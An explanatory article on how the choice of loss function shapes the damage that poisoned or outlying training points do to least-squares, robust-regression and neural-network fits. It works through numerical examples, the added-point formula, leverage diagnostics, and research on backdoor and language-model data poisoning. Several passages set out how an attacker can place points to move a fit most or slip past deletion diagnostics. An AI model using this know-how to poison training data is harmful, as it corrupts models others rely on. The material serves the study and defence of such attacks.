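# How the loss function governs the effect of poisoned outliers on least-squares and neural-network fits

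## Losses, outliers and poisoned training points

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with known answers. The task is called regression when the answers are numbers, such as house prices, and classification when they are categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. In both cases, a loss function measures how bad each wrong prediction is, and training means choosing the model's parameters to minimize the total loss over the training examples.

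Some training examples are bad because a sensor fails, a clerk drops a decimal point, or someone plants a false record to make the model go wrong. How far one such example can pull the fitted model away from the rest of the data depends on both the loss function and the model. Least-squares lines have a reputation for following a single extreme point a long way, while neural networks are reputed to cope rather well with bad data. Some or all of this difference comes from the loss function, but someone comparing the two reputations may credit it to the network.

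### Residual, margin and loss derivative

Write x for an example's inputs, y for its target (the right answer) and f(x) for the model's prediction. With N examples, training minimises

(1/N) × [ L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(y_N, f(x_N)) ]

where L is the loss. Some writers minimise the sum and some the average, but for a fixed data set dividing by N makes no difference to which parameters win. Hastie (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, gives the training problem in this form for a whole family of models, among them neural networks with one hidden layer, and leaves the choice of L open. The loss and the model occupy separate slots in the formula, and one can change either without touching the other. A bad example, for its part, enters the sum through a single term, its own. Whatever it does to the fit, it does through that term.

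In regression, the natural measure of error is the residual, the observed value minus the value the model predicts. Least squares is named for squared loss, which is the square of the residual. In a table from Rosenberg's (2018) lecture slides for a New York University course, a residual of 10 gives a squared loss of 100, and a residual of 50 gives 2,500.

Classification needs a different measure, because a category has no numerical distance from a prediction. With two classes, the label is usually coded as +1 or −1, and the model outputs a score whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin is the label times the score. A score of 2 has a margin of 2 if the label is +1 and −2 if the label is −1, and a negative margin means the model chose the wrong class. Hastie describes the margin as the counterpart of the residual. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a large residual is bad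 in either direction, while a margin is bad only when it is negative.

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score s into a probability for the class +1, and the loss is then log(1 + e^(−margin)). *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, treats "cross-entropy" and "logistic loss" as two names for this two-class formula. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if it is −1.

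The rate at which a point's loss changes with the model's prediction, called the loss derivative, matters more here than the loss itself. Suppose a point has a residual of 3 under squared loss, so its loss is 9. Raising the prediction by 0.01 reduces the residual to 2.99 and the loss to about 8.94. The loss falls by about 0.06 for a step of 0.01, so the loss derivative is about −6. Its sign gives the direction in which the point pulls the prediction, and its size gives the strength of the pull. Under squared loss, that strength grows in proportion to the residual.

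Training does not move predictions directly, though. It moves parameters. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of a small change in one parameter on one point's loss is a product:

(loss derivative) × (rate at which the prediction at that point changes with the parameter).

The loss function determines the left-hand factor and the model determines the right-hand one. For the slope of a straight line, the right-hand factor is the input x. For a weight deep inside a network, it is a long expression that involves every later layer. The two factors are not fully separate, because the loss derivative depends on the current prediction, which comes from the model. A flexible enough network can fit a bad point exactly, at which point the residual is zero and the pull stops. Fitting every training point exactly, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation.

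### Outliers by accident and by design

Suppose most of the inputs in a data set lie between 0 and 10, and the targets follow the line y = 2x with a little noise. In *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) would call the point (5, 100) a vertical outlier, because its input is ordinary but its target is extreme. The point (50, 0) is a bad leverage point, because its input is far from all the others and its target breaks the pattern. The point (50, 100) is a good leverage point, because its input is also distant but it sits on the line. Leverage is the capacity of a point to move a fit because its inputs lie far from those of the other points. It appears in the right-hand factor of the product above. For a line's slope, that factor is ten times as large for an input of 50 as for an input of 5.

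*Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates the types by adding one point of each kind in turn to a sample of 20 points, and it calls only the bad leverage point harmful. That is fair for the points it shows, but it doesn't settle what a vertical outlier can do when its target can be arbitrarily extreme. Even a good leverage point makes the fit more precise only if the model and the point are both right. Otherwise, as *Elliptical Insights* notes, the extra precision is an illusion.

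Residuals from a least-squares fit can fail to reveal outliers, because leverage points pull the line towards themselves. Hubert and colleagues warn that the most harmful outliers may shift the model so much that it fits them well, leaving them with small residuals. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) therefore measures residuals from a robust fit, which a minority of bad points cannot shift far, and plots them against the distance of each point's inputs from the bulk of the data.

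All of this changes in classification, where a label is +1 or −1 and so cannot be extreme. The closest equivalent to a vertical outlier is a mislabelled example with ordinary inputs, and the closest to a bad leverage point is a mislabelled example with distant inputs. Classification therefore limits the kinds of bad points that can occur, whatever the loss function.

How much damage to expect from bad points depends a good deal on where they come from. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, made outliers for a regression test by replacing a fraction of the targets with random draws from a normal distribution. They point out that this noise has no structure, so a method may recover the pattern in the clean data even when most of the points are outliers. An adversary chooses points for their effect on the fit, so a method can't rely on the same lack of structure.

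An adversary does not need extreme points either. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), a study of attacks on linear regression, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues let the attacker set both the inputs and the targets of the planted points, but only within the range of the clean data. Poisoned points and outliers are thus overlapping categories, and a poisoned outlier is a point that is both planted and extreme.

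### Kinds of poisoning

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Poisoning attacks differ mainly in the adversary's goal.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to worsen the model's predictions in general. NIST calls it availability poisoning, since a model that is wrong often enough is effectively unavailable for use. In an early case from 2008, an attack made spam filters reject more legitimate mail. This kind of damage usually shows up in standard performance measures.

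Backdoor poisoning aims to make a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The adversary has to influence the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. The model should work normally on all other inputs, so a test on clean data may not reveal the backdoor. NIST also recognises targeted poisoning, which changes the predictions on a few selected examples and needs no trigger.

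An outlier that drags a regression line does indiscriminate damage, because it makes the line worse for everybody. A backdoor's success rate is therefore weak evidence about this kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) separate the two in their work on language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They measure how much poison raises perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on clean data, and they leave backdoor success aside.

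The usual measure of an attacker's budget is the poison fraction, written ε, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If an attacker adds 25 points to 100 clean ones, ε is 25/125, or 20%, and not 25%. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier research rarely considered rates above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can seldom control more. For language models, Halder and colleagues count the share in tokens, the word fragments that such models read. In their theory the training loss becomes a mixture:

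(1 − ε) × (loss on clean data) + ε × (loss on poison).

A full description of an outlier attack has to give both the poison fraction and how extreme the poisoned points are, because the fraction limits only the number of points.

### The four combinations of loss and model

"Least squares" refers to a loss and "neural network" to a model, so comparing a least-squares line with an ordinary neural-network classifier changes both at once, and we can't tell which change caused any difference between them. The comparison also hides the fact that a neural network trained on squared loss is itself a least-squares fit.

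Crossing two models with two losses gives four combinations.

| | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | Ordinary least-squares regression | Logistic regression |
| **Neural network** | Network regression, and some network classifiers | The usual network classifier, and language models |

All four exist in practice. Jagielski and colleagues attack linear models with squared loss. In a talk on support vector machines, Hastie (2004) shows that a linear score combined with the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) is logistic regression. For network classifiers, *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) describes cross-entropy as the default choice.

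The remaining combination is a network classifier with squared loss. With labels of +1 and −1, the squared residual (label − score)² equals (1 − margin)², so squared loss is a function of the margin like any other classification loss. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained well-known language, speech and vision networks with squared loss and with cross-entropy, using settings from the published literature. They compared accuracy on standard benchmarks and did not study poisoning, but the question here calls for the same design, in which the network stays the same and the loss changes.

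The loss varies along each row of the table, and the model varies down each column. The comparison people usually have in mind is diagonal, so it changes both. Cross-entropy needs classes, whereas squared loss works with either classes or numerical targets. A comparison along a row therefore isolates the effect of the loss only if the task stays the same, which in this table means classification on both sides. On a regression task, the alternatives to squared loss have to be other regression losses.

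### Exponential loss, exponentiated scores and tilted losses

The word "exponentiated" causes a similar muddle, since it turns up in three unrelated-looking places.

AdaBoost builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it has got wrong. It minimises the exponential loss, e^(−margin). *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) shows that this loss is related to least squares, because minimising it is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared standardised residuals from logistic regression.

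Cross-entropy exponentiates the scores. To obtain probabilities for several classes, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the correct class is the one with score 0, the loss is −log(0.09), or about 2.4. The exponential is there to make the numbers positive, and the logarithm that follows largely undoes it. (Hastie's textbook writes the two-class formula as log(1 + e^(−2 × margin)), because it takes the score to be half the log-odds. The factor of 2 is a matter of units.)

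The tilted loss exponentiates the losses themselves. Li and colleagues start from any loss at all, squared loss included, and replace the plain average by

(1/t) × log[ average of e^(t × loss) ]

where the tilt t is a number that the user picks. As t approaches 0 this returns to the plain average. A positive t raises the weight of high-loss points and a negative t lowers it. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later studied the negative case for training data with noisy outliers.

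For an outlier with a margin of −10, the exponential loss is about 22,000 and the cross-entropy loss is about 10. A tilted loss can magnify or suppress the effect of the same point, depending on the sign of the tilt parameter t.

### What calculation, theorem and experiment can establish

A linear model with squared loss has an explicit formula for the best fit, so one can calculate exactly how an added point changes the fit for any dataset. Two quantities from robust statistics summarise such calculations. The influence function is the first-order change in a fit when a small weight is placed on one added point. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of altered points that can move an estimate to arbitrary values. A method can look robust by one measure and not by the other, because the influence function concerns slight contamination and the breakdown point concerns complete failure.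 Neural networks generally have no formula for the fit. One can still calculate the loss derivative exactly, but it measures only the pull on a prediction, not how the network responds to that pull.

A theorem can apply to networks without anyone solving for the fit, and to attacks that nobody has tried, but only under assumptions that may be far from practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems on tilting assume generalised linear models, a class that includes least squares and logistic regression. For deep networks they offer test results instead.

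Experiments use real networks and real data. A good one changes a single thing. For each poisoned language model, Halder and colleagues trained a clean twin with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. But an experiment's results cover only the attacks it tested. A successful attack shows that the model was vulnerable in that setting, while a failed one leaves open that a better attack may still succeed. NIST makes the same point about defences, most of which practitioners adopt because they appear to work, without proof that they will withstand the next technique.

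## How one point moves a least-squares fit

The effect of one added point on a least-squares line follows algebraically from just the condition that defines the best fit.

Put the inputs in a table X, with one row per example and one column per coefficient, the targets in a column y and the coefficients in a column β. The prediction for an example with inputs x is x′β, which means each input times its coefficient, added up. (The prime turns a column into a row.)

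Under squared loss, each example pulls on the coefficients in proportion to its residual times its inputs. At the best fit the pulls cancel, so residual times inputs, summed over all the examples, comes to zero. Rearranging that condition gives the normal equations:

X′Xβ = X′y

A line through the origin has one coefficient, the slope. X′X is then the sum of the squared inputs, X′y is the sum of each input times its target, and the least-squares slope is X′y divided by X′X.

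### The added-point formula

Now add a point (x₀, y₀) and call the new coefficients β + δ. Each side of the normal equations gains one term:

(X′X + x₀x₀′)(β + δ) = X′y + x₀y₀

Subtracting the old equations leaves

X′Xδ = x₀ × (y₀ − x₀′β − x₀′δ)

The bracket is the added point's residual from the new fit. Call it e₀, and call its residual from the old fit r₀ = y₀ − x₀′β. If the clean data determine the coefficients uniquely, X′X has an inverse and δ = (X′X)⁻¹x₀e₀. The prediction at the added point therefore rises by h₀e₀, where h₀ = x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀. Its residual falls by the same amount, so e₀ = r₀ − h₀e₀, or e₀ = r₀/(1 + h₀). Putting this back gives the exact change in the coefficients:

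δ = (X′X)⁻¹x₀ × (y₀ − x₀′β) / (1 + h₀)

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, presents this as Gauss's updating formula for data that arrive one point at a time. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, derive the same expression for a poisoned point, so the algebra is the same whether the point is a typing error or an attack.

If the residual from the old fit, y₀ − x₀′β, is zero, nothing moves, however remote the point is.

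The vector (X′X)⁻¹x₀ determines which coefficients move and in what proportion. For example, a line fitted with an intercept to ten points at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1) has slope 1 and intercept 0. Adding a point at (0, −1000) lowers the intercept to about −47.6 and leaves the slope at exactly 1. Adding one at (1, −1000) instead lowers both coefficients by 45.5.

The number h₀ is the leverage of the new point, measured against the old data. As x₀ moves far from the other inputs, h₀ grows with the square of the distance. It appears in the denominator because a high-leverage point quickly pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual.

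The squared changes in the predictions at the old points add up to h₀r₀²/(1 + h₀)², so the total change depends only on the new point's leverage and residual, not separately on its direction. *Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (2024), a study of regression on private data, also uses this quantity, because hiding whether a person's record was in the data requires adding noise at least as large as the shift that the record causes.

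### Twenty points and one addition

For the same twenty points, the squared inputs sum to 20 and so do the products of input and target, so the least-squares line through the origin has slope 20/20 = 1.

With the vertical outlier (1, −1000) added, direct calculation gives a slope of (20 − 1000)/(20 + 1) = −980/21, or −46.67. The formula gives the same result. The residual is −1000 − 1 = −1001, and the direction and h₀ are both 1/20, so the slope changes by (1/20) × (−1001)/1.05 = −47.67, from 1 to −46.67.

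If the added point is instead the bad leverage point (10, −10), calculating the slope directly gives (20 − 100)/(20 + 100) = −80/120, or −0.667. In the formula, the residual is −20, the direction is 10/20 and h₀ is 100/20 = 5. The slope therefore changes by 0.5 × (−20)/6 = −1.667, from 1 to −0.667, which matches the direct calculation. At an input of 10, a residual of size 20 is enough to reverse the sign of the slope, while at an input of 1 the same residual would have left the slope at about 0.05.

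The target y₀ enters the formula only through the residual, so the fit changes linearly with y₀. At an input of 1, each unit increase in y₀ shifts the slope by 1/21, however large y₀ already is, so any slope is reachable with a suitable y₀. The only exception for this line is an input of exactly 0, where the direction is zero and the target has no effect.

The shift in slope per unit of residual depends on the added point's input, x₀, and equals x₀/(20 + x₀²). It is largest near an input of 4.5 and then declines, so a point at an input of 100 shifts the slope less per unit of residual than a point at an input of 1. But the point's effect on the prediction at its own input keeps growing with distance. The new prediction there is a weighted average of the old prediction and y₀, with weight h₀/(1 + h₀) on y₀. That weight is 5/6 for an input of 10 and 500/501 for an input of 100, so the line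 comes closer to passing through the added point as x₀ grows.

### A breakdown point of 1/n

Hubert and colleagues follow Donoho and Huber in defining the breakdown point of a finite data set by replacing points instead of adding them. Replacing one of the points at (1, 1) with (1, y₀) gives a slope of (19 + y₀)/20, which again grows without limit as y₀ grows, so altering one point out of n is enough to move the fit arbitrarily far. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible value, for both least squares and the sample mean. Writers often round this to 0% because 1/n approaches zero as the data set grows.

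In a larger data set, a poisoned point needs a larger residual to shift the fit by a given amount. With n clean points at inputs of 1 and −1, a poisoned point at an input of 1 needs a residual of n + 1 to move the slope by 1, which is 21 for 20 clean points and 20,001 for 20,000. But an attacker who can set the target to any number can make the residual that large, so the breakdown point stays at one point in n.

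### Leverage and small residuals

Software reports a second form of leverage after the fit. The predictions at all the data points are a fixed matrix times the targets. Statisticians call this matrix, H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, the hat matrix because it turns the targets y into the predictions ŷ ("y-hat"). The leverage of point i in this form is the matrix's diagonal entry hᵢ, the rate at which the prediction at that point changes with the point's own target. Ding shows that these entries lie between 0 and 1 and average p/n, where p is the number of coefficients. In a model with an intercept, hᵢ equals 1/n plus a term that grows with the squared distance of the point's inputs from their average.

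If a new point has leverage h₀ against the old data, its leverage once it is part of the fit is hᵢ = h₀/(1 + h₀), which is the weight in the average above. Its residual from the new fit is (1 − hᵢ) times its residual from the old fit. If hᵢ is 0.99, the new residual is 1% of the old one.

The table gives the results for the line through the origin, with one bad point added to the twenty clean ones each time.

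| Added point | Leverage in the fit | New slope | Its residual before | Its residual after | Size of each clean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1000) | 0.048 | −46.67 | −1001 | −953.3 | 47.67 |
| (10, −10) | 0.833 | −0.667 | −20 | −3.33 | 1.67 |
| (100, −100) | 0.998 | −0.996 | −200 | −0.40 | 2.00 |

The vertical outlier is obvious in a list of residuals, but the point at (100, −100) has the smallest residual in the data set, a fifth the size of every clean point's. Deleting the points with the largest residuals would therefore remove clean ones.

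Dividing each residual by its expected spread helps, because that spread contains the factor √(1 − hᵢ). The resulting standardised residual is about 4.5 for all three added points, well above the clean ones. Cook's distance goes further and measures what happens when the point is gone. It adds up the squared changes in all the predictions on deleting point i, then divides by p times the estimated noise variance. Ding gives an equivalent form:

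Cook's distance = (standardised residual)² × hᵢ / (p × (1 − hᵢ))

For the three added points it comes to 1, 100 and 10,000. A common rule of thumb treats values above 1 as a cause for concern. By that rule the vertical outlier is a borderline case, even though it moved the slope by far the most. The reason is the division by the noise variance, which a wild target inflates along with everything else. So Cook's distance ranks points by how far they move the fit relative to the scatter around it, and a low value doesn't mean that the coefficients have stayed put. (The example exaggerates a little, because the clean points have no scatter of their own.)

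Diagnostics of this kind work well in a simulation by Ding. He draws 100 points around a line, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and adds 8 to one target, first at the end of the range and then in the middle. The plots expose the altered point both times. It is easy to detect because even the endpoint has a leverage of only about 0.04 and so keeps 96% of its discrepancy. Ding recommends these checks as part of any exploratory analysis and says that modern analysts seldom run them.

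Deleting one point at a time can miss a group of outliers. If (100, −100) is added twice to the twenty clean points, removing either copy changes the slope only from −0.998 to −0.996, because the other copy keeps the line almost unchanged. Cook's distance is about 0.02 for each copy, down from 10,000 for a single copy, and each copy's standardised residual drops to about 0.14 in size, below that of the clean points. Each copy still has a high leverage of 0.4995, but further copies would lower it, since s points with identical inputs can have a leverage of at most 1/s each. Leverage alone can't show that a point is poisoned, because a good leverage point with the same input has the same leverage.

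Statisticians have long used a synthetic data set by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass, with 75 points and three input variables, as a standard example of the problem. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) notes that the data set's ten outliers have least-squares residuals too small to draw attention. Methods that first fit all the data and then discard suspicious points one by one can fail for the same reason.

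### Ridge penalties and limits on values

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the total squared loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The derivation above still holds with X′X + λI in place of X′X, where I is the identity matrix. In the twenty-point example, setting λ = 20 adds 20 to the denominator of the slope, so the clean slope drops to 20/40 = 0.5. Adding the point (1, −1000) changes the slope to −980/41 ≈ −23.9, and adding (10, −10) instead changes it to −80/140 ≈ −0.57.

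This penalty roughly halves the damage from the vertical outlier, but it also halves the correct slope. The fit still moves in proportion to y₀, so for any fixed λ one point can move it arbitrarily far, and the breakdown point remains 1/n. The penalty also does little against remote inputs. With the outlier at (100, −100), the ridge slope is −0.994, almost the same as without the penalty, because λ is tiny compared with the squared input of 10,000.

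Other penalties are no more robust. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) gives it a breakdown point of 1/n. *Robust penalized least squares of depth trimmed residuals regression for high-dimensional data* (2023) reports that most leading penalised methods have the worst possible breakdown point, including the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. A penalty restrains the coefficients but does not change the loss on each point.

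A limit on the values that a point can take is much more effective, because a single point can then no longer flatten the line and the damage depends on the poison fraction. Suppose the system rejects any input or target outside the range from −1 to 1, which all twenty clean points satisfy. The single point that lowers the slope most is (1, −1) or its mirror image (−1, 1), and it lowers the slope to 19/21, or 0.905. Five such points, a poison fraction of 20%, lower it to 15/25 = 0.6. Flattening the line takes twenty, half of the enlarged data set.

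The limit has to be tight, though, because a range taken from the data extends to the most extreme clean point. If the clean data also contained the good leverage point (10, 10), that range would let in (10, −10), which alone would reduce the slope from 1 to 0.09.

Li, Lai and Cui cap the size of the whole point, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared inputs and squared target. Their attacker has seen all the data and wants to change one chosen coefficient, perhaps to make an important variable look irrelevant. The optimisation problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck on a second-best answer, but they find an exact solution for the worst single point, which always reaches the cap. The most damage one point can do under such a cap is therefore finite, and a defender who knows the clean data can calculate it in advance.

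### The worst positions within a range

In all these cases the attacker sets the target as well as the inputs. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study an attacker with much less freedom. Their setting is the learned index, a database structure that predicts where a record's key sits in a sorted list. Many learned indexes make the prediction with least-squares lines. The input is the key and the target is its rank, 1 for the smallest key, 2 for the next and so on. (Ranks plotted against keys trace out the cumulative distribution function, up to scale.)

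The attacker can insert only new whole-number keys, strictly between the smallest and largest legitimate ones. Each key's target is its rank in the sorted order, so the attacker cannot give a key an extreme target. But each insertion raises the rank of every larger key by one, so a single poisoned key also changes the targets of legitimate points. The attacker also has a different aim, which is to maximise the mean squared error of the refitted line over all the keys, because larger errors make the database search longer for each record.

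Sato and colleagues prove that the most damaging single key always lies directly next to a legitimate one. As a poisoned key moves through an empty gap between two legitimate keys, all the ranks stay the same. The error of the refitted line may rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so it is highest at one end of the gap. In their example, the legitimate keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the worst addition is 12. By direct calculation, adding 12 raises the mean squared error from about 0.13 to 0.30.

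When an attacker adds several poisoned keys, they prove that each key in the worst set is either adjacent to a legitimate key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poisoned keys. Earlier researchers chose poisoned keys one at a time, taking the most damaging each time, and found that this matched an exhaustive search in their tests. The seven keys above are a counterexample, because the worst pair is 37 and 38, which does not include 12, the most damaging single key.

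Another theorem covers an easier version of the problem, in which poisoned keys may repeat or coincide with legitimate ones and the line's slope is fixed. The worst attack in this version either puts all the poisoned keys at one value or divides them between the two ends of the range. Sato and colleagues construct small key sets where the worst attack on the original problem looks different. The theorem still gives a quickly computed upper bound on the error that any attack allowed in the original problem can cause. In 3,000 test cases, this bound was never more than 1.25 times the error that the one-at-a-time method caused.

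These results depend on the attacker being unable to choose the target. When the attacker can choose it within a range, as in the twenty-point example, the most damaging point lies in a corner of the permitted region, where its target conflicts with those of the clean points around it. In a learned index, a poisoned point can do harm even where the data are dense. Sato and colleagues found that adding 4% of poisoned keys could multiply the mean squared error by up to ten. They argue that standard robust methods will have difficulty detecting such keys or limiting their effect, because the keys are not outliers. Their examples are Huber regression, whose loss grows more slowly than the square for large residuals, and RANSAC, which fits lines to small random subsets and keeps the line with the most points close to it.

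## How other losses weigh the same point

As a point's error grows, its pull on the fit grows without limit under squared loss, but levels off or falls back to zero under other losses. Fitting the same linear model to the same points with each loss shows how much of least squares' sensitivity to outliers comes from squaring the error.

### The influence function of a general loss

Take any smooth loss and a linear prediction x′β. At the best fit the pulls again cancel: the loss derivative times the inputs, summed over the examples, comes to zero. Now put a small weight w on an added point with inputs x₀. It contributes w × (its loss derivative) × x₀ to the sum, and the coefficients have to shift by some δ to bring the sum back to zero. A shift of δ changes the pulls of the old points by roughly Hδ, where H is the curvature of their total loss (the second derivative of each point's loss times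 xx′, summed). Setting the two contributions against each other and dividing by w gives the influence function:

influence = −H⁻¹ × (loss derivative at the added point) × x₀

The inverse curvature measures how weakly the clean data constrain the fit, and the last factor, x₀, is the same for every loss.

Halving the squared loss changes no fit but makes the strength of a point's pull equal to its residual. H is then X′X, and the influence function is the added-point formula without its denominator, 1 + h₀. Omitting the denominator matters little for the vertical outlier (1, −1000), where the influence function predicts a change in slope of −50.05 and the exact change is −47.67. It matters much more for the bad leverage point (10, −10), where the predicted change is −10 and the exact change is −1.67. The influence function therefore shows which factors matter, but measuring the effect of a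 remote point requires refitting.

The losses below differ in the middle factor. The table gives the strength of the pull for a residual of size r.

| Loss | Strength of pull | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (halved) | r | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | r up to 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | r / (1 + r²) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
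| Welsch, scale 1 | r × e^(−r²/2) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tukey, cut-off 5 | r × (1 − r²/25)² up to 5, then 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute loss is the size of the residual. Huber loss is half the squared residual up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. Tukey, Welsch and Cauchy losses are redescending, meaning that their derivatives return towards zero for very large errors. Tukey and Welsch losses are also bounded, but Cauchy loss grows logarithmically without limit.

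### The twenty points refitted

The clean data are again ten points at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1). A line through the origin fitted to these points has slope 1 under every loss in the table.

Under absolute loss, a point's loss is |y − bx|, which equals |x| · |b − y/x|. The best slope is therefore a weighted median of the ratios y/x, with each point weighted by |x|. The clean points have a total weight of 20, all at the ratio 1. Adding the outlier (1, −1000) puts a weight of 1 at the ratio −1000, and adding (10, −10) instead puts a weight of 10 at the ratio −1. Neither is enough to move the median, so the slope stays at exactly 1 in both cases. But a point at (x₀, −x₀) has a weight of x₀, so the slope jumps from 1 to −1 once x₀ passes 20.

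Under Huber loss with a threshold of 1, the clean points pull the slope up with a total strength of 20 × (1 − b), provided their residuals are below the threshold. The outlier's pull on the prediction is 1, so its pull on the slope is x₀. These balance at b = 1 − x₀/20. The outlier at (1, −1000) gives a slope of 0.95, and would still do so if its target were −1,000,000. The outlier at (10, −10) gives 0.5. At x₀ = 20 the slope reaches 0, and just past 20 it drops to about −0.95, because the clean points' residuals are now above the threshold and their pull can't increase.

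For the point at (100, −100), Huber loss gives a slope of −0.998, slightly worse than the −0.996 from least squares. At that slope the outlier's residual is only 0.2, which is below the threshold, so Huber loss doesn't reduce the outlier's influence. It does halve the pull of the clean points, because their residuals are almost 2.

| Added point | Squared | Absolute | Huber | Tukey, search from slope 0 | Tukey, search from the least-squares slope |
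|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1000) | −46.67 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | −46.67 |
| (10, −10) | −0.667 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (100, −100) | −0.996 | −1 | −0.998 | 1 | −0.997 |

A bounded derivative thus limits the effect of vertical outliers but not of high-leverage points. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) uses the same decomposition to show that Huber loss limits the residual factor of each point's pull to the threshold but leaves the input factor as large as the input. An attacker who controls both coordinates can set the slope of the absolute-loss line to any value c by placing a single point at (x₀, cx₀) with x₀ above 20. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, no better than for least squares. In *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020) describe this as a classical result for convex losses in general, meaning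 those whose graph never curves downwards.

Huber loss still helps considerably when nobody has tampered with the inputs. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) examines how many points must be deleted from a real data set before a coefficient changes sign. In all but one of the data sets, a greedy search had to delete considerably more points under Huber loss than under least squares. In the exception, five deletions were enough. The advantage depends on the data containing extreme targets, and according to the paper, there should be little or no advantage on well-behaved data.

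The obvious way to deal with leverage is to examine the inputs before fitting. Pensia and colleagues filter out points until the remaining inputs have roughly the same spread in every direction, then fit with Huber loss. They prove that this method is robust to adversarial changes to inputs and targets at the same time. For Gaussian inputs with known covariance, the part of the error due to contamination is nearly proportional to the fraction of altered points. The method requires some knowledge of what clean inputs look like, which is reasonable to assume for some data but unrealistic for other data. The filter can also discard good leverage points.

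### Losses that let go of a point

Redescending losses handle leverage differently, because their derivative falls to zero or close to it once the residual is large enough. Where the derivative is exactly zero, a point adds nothing to the gradient, however large its input. With a cut-off of 5, Tukey loss gives every added point in the table zero weight at slope 1, where the clean points fit perfectly.

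Slope 1 is also the best fit overall because this Tukey loss is capped at 25/6, or about 4.17, per point. At slope 1 the total loss is 4.17, all of it from the outlier. At slope −1 the point (100, −100) adds no loss, but each clean point has a residual of 2 and adds about 1.70, for a total of 33.9. An attacker would need nine copies of the point to make the total loss lower at slope −1 than at slope 1, whereas one copy is enough under absolute loss.

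A downhill search can miss the best fit. In the last column of the table, the search starts at the least-squares slope. With (100, −100) in the data, the least-squares line already passes close to the outlier, so Tukey loss treats the outlier as a good point with a small residual. Descent stops at −0.997, a local minimum. With (1, −1000), the least-squares line is so bad that every residual, including those of the clean points, exceeds the cut-off. All the pulls are therefore zero, and the slope stays at its starting value.

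The search would succeed for the point (1, −1000) if it started from the absolute-loss fit, but not for (100, −100), where the absolute-loss slope is −1. Statisticians therefore usually start a redescending fit from an estimate that also resists leverage.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators*, give conditions under which a non-convex loss has only one point where descent can stop. They consider a linear model in which a fraction δ of the errors come from an arbitrary distribution. Every stopping point lies within some distance of the true coefficients, and the bound on that distance grows in proportion to δ/(1 − δ). Around the true coefficients there is also a region where the total loss curves upwards in every direction, so it can contain at most one stopping point. The region they can guarantee shrinks as δ grows. When δ is small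 enough, all the stopping points fall inside the region, so there is only one, and descent finds it from any start. With more outliers the argument fails, and they remark with some surprise that outliers make the fit harder to compute as well as less accurate.

The theorem assumes that both clean and contaminated points have thin-tailed inputs, and it limits the size of the coefficients in the search. The first condition excludes a point like (100, −100), and the second excludes starting the search at a coefficient like −46.67. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the table, but it also doesn't cover an attacker who can set the inputs.

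The difficulty also appears when the training procedure, rather than the loss function, ignores outliers. *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (2020) analyses a method that draws several examples at each step and updates the model only on the one it currently fits best. With outliers present, the objective this method effectively minimises can have several local minima far from the true fit, some of which may be worse than the answer from ordinary training.

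### Regression losses in high dimensions

Unlike a fit with twenty points and one coefficient, modern regressions often have nearly as many coefficients as examples. In *Asymptotic Characterisation of the Performance of Robust Linear Regression*, Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2024) calculate the errors of squared, absolute and Huber loss exactly in the limit where both numbers grow at a fixed ratio. They include a ridge penalty in all three fits and tune the penalty and the Huber threshold to their best values.

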